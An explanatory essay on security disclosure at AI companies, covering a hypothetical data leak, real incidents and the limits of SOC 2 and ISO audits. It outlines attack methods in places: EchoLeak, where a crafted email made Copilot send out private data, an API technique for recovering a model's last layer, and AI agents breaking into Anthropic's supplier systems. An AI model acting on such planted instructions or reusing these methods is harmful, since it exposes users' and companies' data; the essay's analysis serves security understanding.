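The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's bounty for biology jailbreaks is much stricter. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal almost anything else, including the other participants' names and information about the models they tested. Anthropic may keep, use and publish their submissions indefinitely. In return, participants get express permission to attack a model, which is better practical protection than most researchers have.

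### A stranger's letter in the reply

Suppose a researcher is testing how a hosted model handles very long prompts, and one reply ends with part of a letter to an insurance policyholder, including a name and claim number. The model may have invented the letter, or the serving software may have mixed up two customers' cached text. Testing with two accounts of her own doesn't help much, because she can't control whose text comes back.

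She repeats the prompt 30 times and gets three more letters. She finds one of the policyholders online, deletes the letters, and reports the problem without asking for money. The company replies that language models make things up, and closes the report. She answers that she will publish in 90 days, without the names.

The researcher received the first letter by accident, and Anthropic's rules allow for accidental access if she reports it. Her repeat attempts are harder to excuse, because by then she suspected that she was reading strangers' mail. Anthropic's rules also allow only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" a flaw. She would reply that one odd paragraph proves nothing, and that companies close reports without proof. A federal prosecutor should still decline the case if the evidence shows good faith, but the insurer could sue.

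The companies have the better argument about the repeated requests. A thief collecting letters would have sent the same 30 prompts, and the company could have settled the question by searching its own records for the first letter. The researcher should have stopped after that letter and reported the time of the request. But the company can reasonably expect this only if it accepts such a report without a full demonstration and searches its records.

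Her case for publishing is stronger. If the company believes the model invented the letters, it has no flaw to keep secret. If it later found and fixed a flaw, the danger has passed, and her article may be the only way the insurer learns of the leak. An unfixed flaw would justify a delay, but then the company should reopen the report and tell her so. Setting a publication date isn't extortion, because she has asked for nothing and has given the company time to act.

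Under rules like Anthropic's, a researcher whose report the company had dismissed would still need its written confirmation before publishing. If she published without it, the company would decide whether she had acted in good faith. If her duty of silence ended once the company fixed the flaw or rejected her report, the company would lose this veto, but the flaw would still stay secret while engineers worked on it.

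## What have real incidents shown about outside reporting?

The dispute over the policyholders' letters is invented, but a real one began in October 2026. A start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems while working under Anthropic's bug bounty. The two companies disagree about how serious the access was and whether Cathedral followed the rules.

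### How Cathedral got in

The startup Cathedral says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran, founded Cathedral in 2026 to sell AI security tools to the American government and to businesses. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. The fullest retelling is 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

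Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic, like many companies, uses for administration and sales. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, also mentions HR and IT tools. According to the draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and staff messages on Slack about Anthropic's advanced models.

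Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. The access might therefore have exposed the name and email address of an employee at an insurer that uses Claude, but not the letters the insurer sent Claude to summarise.

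Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the "under 12 hours" in most headlines covers only the part of the search that succeeded. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, failed, and then turned to the business tools. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*, quotes Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, as replying that the hack took "several days". Both figures can be right, since they seem to count from different starting points. The failed attempt is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's own software, but only Anthropic has described it, and a few days' work by one team is a small test.

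Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault lay in the products and how much in the way Anthropic had connected them. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the software company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a major problem. Stamos thought that everyone struggles with the risk of connecting outside applications to a company's systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Stamos works for neither company and had read the draft, so this judgement deserves more weight than most of what the two companies have said about each other.

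An Anthropic spokesperson said of the intrusion, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). "Some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest. The company shut off access "the same day", which could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. An intruder with worse intentions might have copied a good deal before then.

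Only the suppliers could repair the software, so the flaws remained after Cathedral's access was closed. Anthropic disabled the affected products until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and told federal officials about the incident. Anthropic has seen no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral used the flaws. Cathedral says it reported its findings through the programme earlier in October and also notified the suppliers. Nobody has published how long the suppliers took to fix the software.

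### Did Cathedral break the rules?

Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic is probably right about the scope, since it can't authorise attacks on its suppliers. But scope determines what Anthropic owes the researcher, not how dangerous the vulnerability was. A spy who failed to get in directly would also have tried the sales software.

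Anthropic also says that Cathedral did not follow all the bounty's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done inside. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

Cathedral needed only one salary record, one transcript and one Slack message to prove that it could access each kind of data. If it opened hundreds, it went too far. The access logs of the affected products should show how many records it opened, and either side could largely settle the dispute by publishing that number.

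The charge of incomplete reporting matters more to customers. When a company finds strange entries in its logs, it has to decide whether they came from the researcher or from somebody else who found the same vulnerability. It can tell only if the researcher has listed everything she did. Complete reporting is especially important with software agents, which may try thousands of things that their operators never look at. A company that allows agents in its bounty program should probably ask for their complete logs.

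Cathedral's draft described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well the country's most sensitive technology is defended. It argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says this exaggerates the findings' implications for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official agreed with Cathedral, telling the Post that "if a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

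Cathedral showed that a small team could read material a foreign intelligence service would want, including staff discussions of unreleased work and information about employees' pay that could help it recruit them as spies. Cathedral didn't show a path from there to the model weights. It may have found one and stopped, as the rules require, or there may have been none. Both companies also had reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

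The weakness was known inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned publicly from the company in September, had criticised its reliance on conventional commercial software. A week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral to test OpenAI's defences, so it seems to have thought well of the start-up's skills.

### A breach at a supplier that no outsider reported

A year earlier, a supplier had exposed the same sort of data at OpenAI. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. Mixpanel traced the incident to "smishing", the use of text messages to trick employees into giving up access.

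According to OpenAI's notice to customers, the export could contain the name and email address on an API account, an approximate location, the browser and operating system, the website the visitor had come from, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include prompts, replies, passwords, API keys or payment details. The obvious use for such a list is more phishing, because an attacker who knows who manages a company's OpenAI account can send that person a convincing email about it.

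Mixpanel found the breach itself, without any help from a bounty or disclosure programme. According to OpenAI's notice, Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November, told OpenAI it was investigating, and handed over the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. Customers therefore heard 17 days after Mixpanel found the breach, and for most of that time OpenAI didn't have the data it needed to work out whom to warn. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

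The Mixpanel incident left less to dispute than the Cathedral case, though some customers asked why an analytics company needed their names and email addresses. That complaint is fair, because Mixpanel could have counted clicks with an anonymous ID.

### How ChatGPT showed people each other's data

Companies also depend on free software that they run themselves. OpenAI had to shut down ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 because of a flaw in redis-py, an open-source library that connects programs to a cache, a fast temporary store of data.

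OpenAI published an explanation of the fault four days later. Its servers reused a pool of open connections to the cache, and each connection returned answers in the same order as the requests. If a server requested Alice's record and then cancelled after the request had gone in but before the answer came out, Alice's record stayed in the connection. If the next request on that connection was for Bob's record, the server received Alice's instead. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the server accepted it and showed it to Bob.

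At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests. Users began to see titles from strangers' chat histories in their own sidebars and posted screenshots on social media. Such leaks had probably been rare before then. OpenAI had no bug bounty yet, so the public complaints served as the reporting channel. In response, OpenAI took the service down that day and brought it back with a patch.

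The users had noticed the less serious part of the problem. When OpenAI examined its logs, it found that the same fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. OpenAI thought very few people had seen someone else's details, because seeing them required opening a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

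The library's maintainers released a patch, then had to release another because cancelled requests could still leak data in other circumstances. The CVE catalogue has a separate entry for each round of repairs, but both entries are for the library, so a customer searching it for flaws in ChatGPT could have missed them.

OpenAI's account led with the bug in the library, which is accurate but slightly understates OpenAI's own responsibility. After the incident, the company added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. If that check had been in place on 20 March, the library bug would have caused error messages but no leak. OpenAI had a longer dispute with Italy's data protection authority, which fined it in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had not notified the authority of the breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

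### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek quickly became famous for a cheap and capable model. The cloud security firm Wiz checked what the company had exposed to the internet, and says it found within minutes a database that anyone could open without a password.

The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. The logs went back to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its finding, though that doesn't establish when the database became reachable. Getting in required no clever technique, because somebody had put an internal tool on a public address without switching on the login.

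Reporting the problem was harder than finding it. Wired reported that Wiz's researchers sent their findings to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody replied, but about half an hour later the database was no longer reachable. A security.txt file would have told the researchers where to send the report. Wiz kept trying without one, but a student with only a few hours to spare might have given up.

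It is still unclear whether anyone else found DeepSeek's database before Wiz did. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that Wiz was probably not the only one to find it because it was so easy to find. DeepSeek could check its access records, if it kept any, but it has not published an answer. Wiz did not have permission to look at the database. It says it only listed the contents, but that still meant reading enough to recognise users' chats.

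### When the product works as designed

A company can easily close an exposed database because nobody needs it to be open, but a flaw that comes from features customers use is harder to fix.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a March 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that ordinary API customers could recover part of a model's weights. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary. *V* is usually tens of thousands or more, and *h* is much smaller. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts a customer sends. Anyone who collects more than *h* full lists can count these directions to find *h*, and can use the directions themselves to recover the last layer,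 up to a change of coordinates.

Some APIs reported the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Each feature was harmless alone, but a patient customer could combine them to work out, one token at a time, the full list of scores that no company had meant to reveal.

For less than $20 in queries, the team recovered the whole last layer of two of OpenAI's small, older models, ada and babbage. It also found the exact value of *h* for the much more popular GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model and can't run by itself, so the attack leaked a trade secret but didn't threaten customers' data.

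The researchers asked for OpenAI's approval before they extracted any weights, confirmed the results with the company and deleted the data. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper came out, which made the attack harder and more expensive. The fix was a drawback for some customers, who had legitimate uses for both features together.

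At OpenAI's request, the paper left out the value of *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three days later, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had worked independently, posted a paper that used a similar method and estimated the value at about 4,096. If OpenAI had assumed that the first report would stay secret while it waited to act, that assumption would have failed within days.

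EchoLeak, the flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's private data, took much longer to fix. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found more related problems in May, and Aim published its findings in June. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that five months was very long for a flaw like this. He said the delay was partly due to how new the problem was and how long it took to reach the right people at Microsoft.

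The cause helps explain the delay. Copilot was supposed to read incoming mail and search the company's files. Microsoft couldn't switch off either function, so it had to close the routes by which the data left, and closing each one led to a search for the next. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and said it had affected no customers. Aim argued that many other assistants have the same underlying weakness. Microsoft's repair covered only one product, so it doesn't show whether Aim is right.

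### Two reports from the autumn of 2026

Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, has found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, the open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that in controlled experiments the firm bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways flawed AI tools could expose private networks. The firm did not report a breach of Anthropic itself. The software's makers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security identified publicly, but many of the dozens it reported privately had not yet been fixed.

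Publicity may get flaws fixed, but this case doesn't establish that, because Alt Security could equally have waited for the fixes before it named those five. The case does show that a shared standard complicates outside reporting. Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model can report it to one operator, but many separate companies and volunteers write software for the protocol, and each has to receive, understand and repair its own copy of what may be the same mistake.

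The other report concerns OpenAI, and the evidence for it is weaker. 凤凰网 briefly mentions that hackers broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with Claude's help. A pseudonymous commentator, claudenews (2026), describes what appears to be the same event in *The part that actually feels alarming is not the bug bounty*. By this account, researchers combined a fault in how a forum handled images with a badly configured session token, the credential that keeps a user logged in. They reached employee accounts less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They then reported the problem through the bug bounty and received $6,500, and OpenAI patched it in 14 hours. These details need better confirmation. If they are right, the reward was small for a route into a leading developer's staff accounts, and it matched the top of the range OpenAI advertised as normal in 2024.

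### Suppliers, settings and the speed of repair

| Incident | Where the fault lay | Who noticed first | How long until the danger ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Open-source library, set off by OpenAI's own change | Users | Same day; the library needed a second patch |
| Model extraction, 2024 | Two API features in combination | Researchers, with OpenAI's approval | Before publication |
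| DeepSeek, 2025 | Database with no login | A security firm | About half an hour after the report |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Assistant that mixed strangers' text with private data | A security firm | About five months |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Supplier's staff, tricked by text messages | The supplier | Too late for the exported data; customers heard after 17 days |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Suppliers' business software | Cathedral; Anthropic's monitoring caught part | Access closed the same day; suppliers' repair time unpublished |

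In three of the six incidents, the fault was at least partly in something the AI company had bought or downloaded. All three exposed personal details of the AI companies' customers or staff. A bounty hunter who kept to the usual scope would have had trouble finding two of these faults, because Mixpanel's systems and Anthropic's sales software belonged to other companies. Without authorising attacks on anyone, AI companies could narrow this gap by telling researchers which outside products hold their data, arranging permission with the most important suppliers, and paying properly for reports about them. The discretionary $100 that Anthropic offers when it coordinates a supplier's repair is a weak incentive.

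Configuration mistakes were the easiest to find and fix. DeepSeek only had to close off a database. But these mistakes can reappear whenever somebody sets up a new server, so a system that passes a check in January may be exposed by March. Constant searching therefore works better than occasional checks, and AI agents make it easy for both attackers and defenders.

How fast a company repairs a flaw seems to depend more on how many people have to change something than on the company's goodwill. DeepSeek was the quickest, although it never replied to messages. Microsoft has one of the most experienced response teams in the industry but took months, because it had to change how a product behaved without breaking it. When suppliers are involved, the AI company can stop using the affected software within a day, as Anthropic did, but it can't resume until someone else finishes the work.

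How quickly a company fixes a flaw is also a limited measure of harm. The payment details in the ChatGPT case were exposed for nine hours, and the DeepSeek database was exposed perhaps for weeks. In both cases, a fast fix could not undo any access by strangers that had already happened.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

Six well-documented incidents can show that something happens. They are a poor guide to how often, because of who chooses to publish.

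Wiz, Aim, Cathedral and Alt Security all sell security products or services, and they attract more customers by publishing alarming flaws at well-known companies. This may explain why no small host of open-weight models is on the list, although such hosts are probably easier to break into. OpenAI had paid for 409 bounty reports by March 2026, and few of them have a public write-up. A missing ownership check that a company fixed in an afternoon would interest few readers, even if it exposed more people than EchoLeak did.

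Companies mostly disclose incidents when they have to. OpenAI wrote to its customers about Mixpanel because their data had been exposed, and it explained the ChatGPT bug after users had posted screenshots. Searches that find nothing also go unreported. If Cathedral had given up after days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, the public would never have heard about those attempts, even though they would have been useful evidence of how well the software resisted attack.

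Published cases can also make repairs look faster than they are, though this bias is less obvious. Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so slow repairs become public late or never. Suppose that companies receive 100 reports on the same day, fix half of them within a week and take two years to fix the rest. A reader who collects the published cases after one year will find only the 50 that were fixed within a week, and will overestimate how quickly the industry makes repairs. The private reports that Alt Security says are still waiting would be missing from such a collection.

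The worst incidents may not appear here, because a thief who copies files through a missing check has no reason to tell anyone. Every intrusion described here came to light because the finder reported it, users complained, or someone's monitoring detected it.

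## What does an annual security audit examine, and how far can a customer rely on it?

Before an insurer sends policyholders' letters to a hosted model, it will usually ask the model company for a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The auditors see internal records that bug hunters cannot. But they mostly check whether the company follows its own security procedures, and do much less to find out whether an attacker could get in anyway.

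### How an auditor reaches an opinion

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 audits, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign the report. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Every audit covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add, if any.

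Exa, which sells a web search service for AI models and agents, chose to be audited on security, availability and confidentiality, and hired the accounting firm Sensiba to do the audit. Exa's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Type 2 Report* is at a public web address, although its cover is marked confidential.

The company also decides which parts of its system the audit covers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, included its evaluation platform, data stores and alerting in its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), but left out developers' test environments. That makes sense if the test environments hold nothing sensitive, but an intruder who started in one of them would be outside the audited area.

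Management then writes a description of the system, lists its controls and signs a statement that all this is accurate. A control is a specific practice that helps to meet one of the criteria. Criterion CC6.2, for example, requires a company to remove people's credentials when they should no longer have access, but lets the company choose how. Exa promises to do this "in a timely manner" when an employee leaves, while METR allows three days, a definite limit that an auditor can check. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria takes judgement, and provides "points of focus" to guide the use of each one.

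Next the auditor collects evidence. Sensiba asked Exa's staff about nearly every control, watched some of the work and inspected documents and settings. To test how Exa handles departures, Sensiba read the checklists for a sample of former employees. For some controls, it read only the written policy, which confirms that Exa has a rule but not that anyone follows it.

If a checklist is missing, the auditor records an exception. One exception rarely changes the overall opinion, which covers whether the controls worked "in all material respects". A report with a favourable opinion can therefore contain several failures. If the failures are serious, the auditor can qualify the opinion or give an adverse one. Sensiba gave Exa a favourable opinion and noted no exceptions in its tests of access, system operations and software changes.

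METR's report is Type I, so its auditor, Insight Assurance, judged only the design of the controls on a single day, 1 August 2025. The opinion holds if the controls "operated effectively", which the auditor didn't test. The report doesn't show whether METR's staff kept following the procedures after that day. A Type I report is a reasonable first step for a company that has just adopted its controls and doesn't yet have months of records, but a customer should ask when the Type II report will follow.

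### What a clean sample can miss

Suppose an AI company made 5,000 changes to staff access during the year, and 250 of them (5%) lacked the required prior approval from a manager. If the auditor checks 25 changes at random, there is about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) that all 25 were properly approved and the report shows no exceptions.

| Share of changes that broke the rule | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
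|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

If an auditor checks a sample of 25 changes and finds that none broke the rule, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of all the changes did. Sensiba doesn't give the sample sizes for its tests of Exa's access controls, so a customer can't do this calculation for those tests.

Sampling is worst at catching a single disastrous mistake. If one of the 5,000 changes opened a database to the internet, as evidently happened at DeepSeek, a sample of 25 would have a 1 in 200 chance of including it. Even then the auditor might pass it, because the auditor checks whether a manager approved the change, and a manager may well have approved it without seeing the danger.

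Software can avoid part of this problem by checking everything it is connected to. Exa uses Vanta, a compliance program that connects to its cloud accounts, code repository and staff laptops and monitors their settings continuously. Sensiba relied on this kind of monitoring to confirm, for example, that sensitive systems required a second login step. A check of every account is better evidence than a check of 25. But a server that nobody remembered to connect would be missing from the results.

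### What ISO certificates add

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to run an information security management system. The company identifies its risks, decides what to do about each, makes someone responsible and reviews the results. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certification body examines the documents first and then checks how the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a full reassessment before renewal.

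Customers see much less of an ISO audit than of a SOC 2 audit. Exa's SOC 2 report runs to 67 pages and lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. An ISO certificate gives the scope and confirms that the company passed. EY CertifyPoint (2024) warns on the ISO certificate it issued to Google that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, because the assessment rests on samples. Most companies claim more than this when they announce a certificate. A customer who has to choose between the two documents should probably ask for the SOC 2 report, because it contains more detail to question.

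ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Fireworks AI's *Data Security* describes it as covering the responsible development and deployment of AI systems, including risk assessment, transparency and reducing bias. The certification body examines how the company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe, so a certified company can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak. ISO/IEC 27001 is more relevant to an insurer worried about leaked letters.

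### Do auditors check how a company handles reported flaws?

SOC 2 criterion CC7.1 requires a company to monitor for changes that introduce new vulnerabilities and find out whether newly discovered ones affect its systems. Control 8.8 in the ISO annex requires a company to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities, judge its exposure and act. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that the AICPA now also directs attention to how companies identify, test and install software patches. None of this requires a company to run a bug bounty or set a deadline for repairs.

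How much an audit reveals depends on the control the company has written. Exa has a process for identifying vulnerabilities through "reputable outside sources" and ranking their risk. Its auditor, Sensiba, tested this by inspecting the tool Exa uses, which doesn't measure how long Exa took to fix anything. METR commits to more. It aims to install critical patches within three days and others within seven, tracks serious vulnerabilities until they are fixed, and gives users a way to report failures and concerns. In a Type II audit, an auditor could check those commitments against METR's records, but METR's report is Type I and doesn't include that check.

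An audit could properly test how a company handles vulnerability reports from outsiders. Suppose a company adopts a control requiring it to acknowledge every report within three business days and repair severe flaws within 30. The auditor would get the full list of reports from HackerOne or Bugcrowd, because an ignored report may never have reached the company's own ticket system, and check the dates in a sample against those deadlines. Anthropic currently promises to act "promptly", which is much harder to test because it isn't a specific deadline.

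Such a test would catch a company that leaves reports unread. It would be less likely to catch the company that wrongly told a researcher her model had invented a policyholder's letter. The file would show a quick reply, a stated reason and a closed ticket, and an accountant might have no way of knowing that the reason was wrong. To check the decision too, an auditor would need a security engineer to repeat some of the rejected attacks.

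A customer can reasonably ask whether the auditor has tested a company's vulnerability disclosure policy. Baseten, which hosts AI models, directs researchers to its policy from its *Trust Center*, the same security page customers visit for audit documents.

### The penetration test that comes with the audit

Companies often offer customers a summary of a penetration test with the audit report. Exa commissions an independent test every year and counts it among its controls under CC7.1. Sensiba inspected the testers' report to confirm that the test had taken place. Its result, "no exceptions noted", would be the same even if the testers had found a way to read every customer's data.

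METR lists penetration tests of its production system among its security commitments, but its table of controls doesn't include them. A customer who saw the commitment and the auditor's favourable opinion in the same document might assume that the opinion covered the tests.

The summary can be good evidence, depending on what access the testers had. Testers with two ordinary accounts could find a missing ownership check on stored files in an hour, while testers with only the company's web address might never reach the file storage. Testers with both accounts and the source code could also look for the same missing check in places nobody had thought to test.

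The insurer should therefore ask which systems the testers attacked, on what dates and with what access, what serious flaws they found, and whether they repeated the attacks after the repairs. If it plans to give the model a mailbox, it also needs to know whether anyone planted instructions in an email to see what the agent would do, since a conventional website test need not include that. Fireworks AI and the model host Together AI both advertise "regular" penetration tests, but that word doesn't specify how often the tests happen or what they cover.

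Even a thorough test covers only the software as it was during the week of testing, and a model company may change its code many times a day.

### What five companies hold

Most large model companies now have the standard documents, so the differences lie mainly in which products they cover.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type II report, listed on its *Trust Portal*, covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and every category except processing integrity. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products. Six of them, including the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, fall under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the related privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27701. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for running customer-facing agents, fall under two of the three.

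The free and personal versions of ChatGPT aren't on that list, so OpenAI's SOC 2 report gives an insurer no assurance about a policyholder's letter that an employee pastes into a personal account.

OpenAI's pages differ on which products its ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers. *Security & privacy* names only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while the product list also includes the coding assistant Codex and the versions of ChatGPT for teachers and healthcare. One page may be out of date, and a customer can check the scope on the certificate. OpenAI also displays a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme next to its audited credentials, but the badge is marked "Self-Assessment", so it doesn't represent an outside audit.

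Anthropic lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and covers consumer products on a separate page. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* includes Agentforce, the cloud platform's service for building AI agents.

The two model hosts differ slightly. Fireworks AI holds everything that Anthropic lists, plus the privacy certificate. It describes its SOC 2 status as "certified", a common mistake. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Two companies with favourable SOC 2 opinions may have promised very different things. Together AI's *Building trust in enterprise AI* (2026) announced an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in June, in addition to the company's SOC 2 Type II report. The certificate's scope includes the security of the third-party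 data centres where Together AI keeps its machines.

| Company | What it lists | What the documents cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001 | API and business products; ISO 42001 also covers consumer products |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II, ISO 27001 and 42001 | Commercial products, including the API |
| Salesforce | SOC 2 reports for successive periods | Einstein Platform and Agentforce |
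| Fireworks AI | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001 | Its model-hosting business |
| Together AI | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 | Its global platform, headquarters and third-party data centres (ISO 27001) |

Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, a short summary of the same audit as the confidential SOC 2 report, without the individual tests. The AI research company Goodfire does so in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*.

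### Reading a report before relying on it

Suppose the insurer is considering Exa for its agent's web searches. The agent's queries could contain a policyholder's name or details of an accident.

The insurer should look first at the period the audit covers. Sensiba examined Exa's controls over 92 days, from 19 June to 18 September 2025. That is long enough to show that the controls were running, but some run so rarely that there was little to test. Exa reviews staff access every quarter, and Sensiba tested this with "a sample of quarters", but the period has room for only one or perhaps two. OpenAI's twelve-month period gives an auditor four such reviews to examine and many more chances to find a lapse.

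Exa runs on Amazon's servers, but Sensiba left Amazon's services out of the audit. This is normal, and METR's auditor did the same. Exa lists what it assumes Amazon does, such as restricting entry to data centres and responding to incidents, and says it reviews Amazon's audit reports. Sensiba's opinion holds only if those assumptions are true. The insurer can ask Amazon for its report, which may also leave out Amazon's suppliers.

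The insurer also has reason to ask about suppliers other than Amazon. Exa names the network company Cloudflare as the provider of its web firewall and encrypted connections, but doesn't list it among the suppliers whose controls it depends on. Exa also sells a research service that returns written summaries, presumably using a language model, but doesn't name a model supplier in its description. Exa may run its own model, but if it doesn't, the insurer's queries could be going to a company that isn't named in the report.

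The insurer should then find the duties left to customers. Exa expects them to manage their own users' access, assess the risks of ready-made integrations, supervise how their staff use the service and plan for outages. The auditor tested none of this. A thief could take the insurer's API key from a badly configured server even if every control in the report worked perfectly.

Customers also need to read the exceptions carefully, because the auditor's opinion on the first pages doesn't mention the minor ones. An exception may be as trivial as a laptop returned late, but most customers would worry if three former engineers could still log in to production a month after leaving, whatever management wrote in reply. A report with no exceptions may mean that the company is well run, that its promises are vague and hard to break, or that the auditor tested small samples.

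Finally, the evidence gets old. Sensiba signed Exa's report about five weeks after the audit period ended, and Insight Assurance signed METR's four and a half months after the single date it covered. The AICPA lets a company display the SOC logo for twelve months after the report is issued, according to the notice in Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025). This limit is one reason companies repeat the audit every year. The audit of Automation Consultants, a software consultancy, covered the six months to 1 October 2025, and the auditor reported on 10 December. The company could therefore display the logo in early December 2026 on evidence more than 14 months old.

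Salesforce handles this better than most companies. Its recent reports each cover five months, and each period starts a month before the previous one ends, so the series has no gaps. It posts each report about six weeks after the period closes. Companies with a gap often offer a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the audit. The letter can be helpful, but no auditor has checked it.

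### The company chooses and pays its auditor

The company that sets the criteria, boundary and controls also hires the auditor, and it can choose a different firm next year. An auditor who finds many exceptions may lose the client to one who finds fewer, and the customers who rely on the report aren't party to the contract.

Financial audits work under the same arrangement and are still useful, because an accountant who signs a false opinion can lose their licence and reputation. But SOC 2 auditors probably have less incentive to look hard. A customer who wants to approve a supplier quickly may only check that a report exists, which makes it difficult for an audit firm to charge more for careful work.

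Compliance software has added to the pressure. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes a flood of vendors offering faster and cheaper reports, and accountants who fear that high volume will reduce quality and objectivity. The software is useful for gathering evidence, and both Exa and METR use it. The risk comes when a vendor also sends its customers to particular auditors. The company is then both the auditor's client and the software vendor's customer, as an ethics article in Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains. If one vendor supplied most of an auditor's clients, the auditor would have a strong reason to pass those clients to avoid upsetting the vendor.

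In response, the AICPA published answers to common questions in March 2026, titled *Effect of the use of software tools on SOC 2® examinations* (2026). Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has also told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, what risks to look for. CertPro, a compliance company, wrote that the AICPA planned to widen its oversight of these reviews from 1 June 2026. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria themselves and is taking comments until mid-January.

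Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out a weakness in peer review: a new accounting firm can issue reports for some time before anyone reviews its work. Lema AI isn't a neutral observer of this market, but its argument rests on the timing rules and is sound. It also quotes an AICPA notice about allegations involving a compliance vendor. In the notice, the AICPA promised to act against members if auditors in the case had broken professional standards, skipped enrolment in peer review or worked without a licence.

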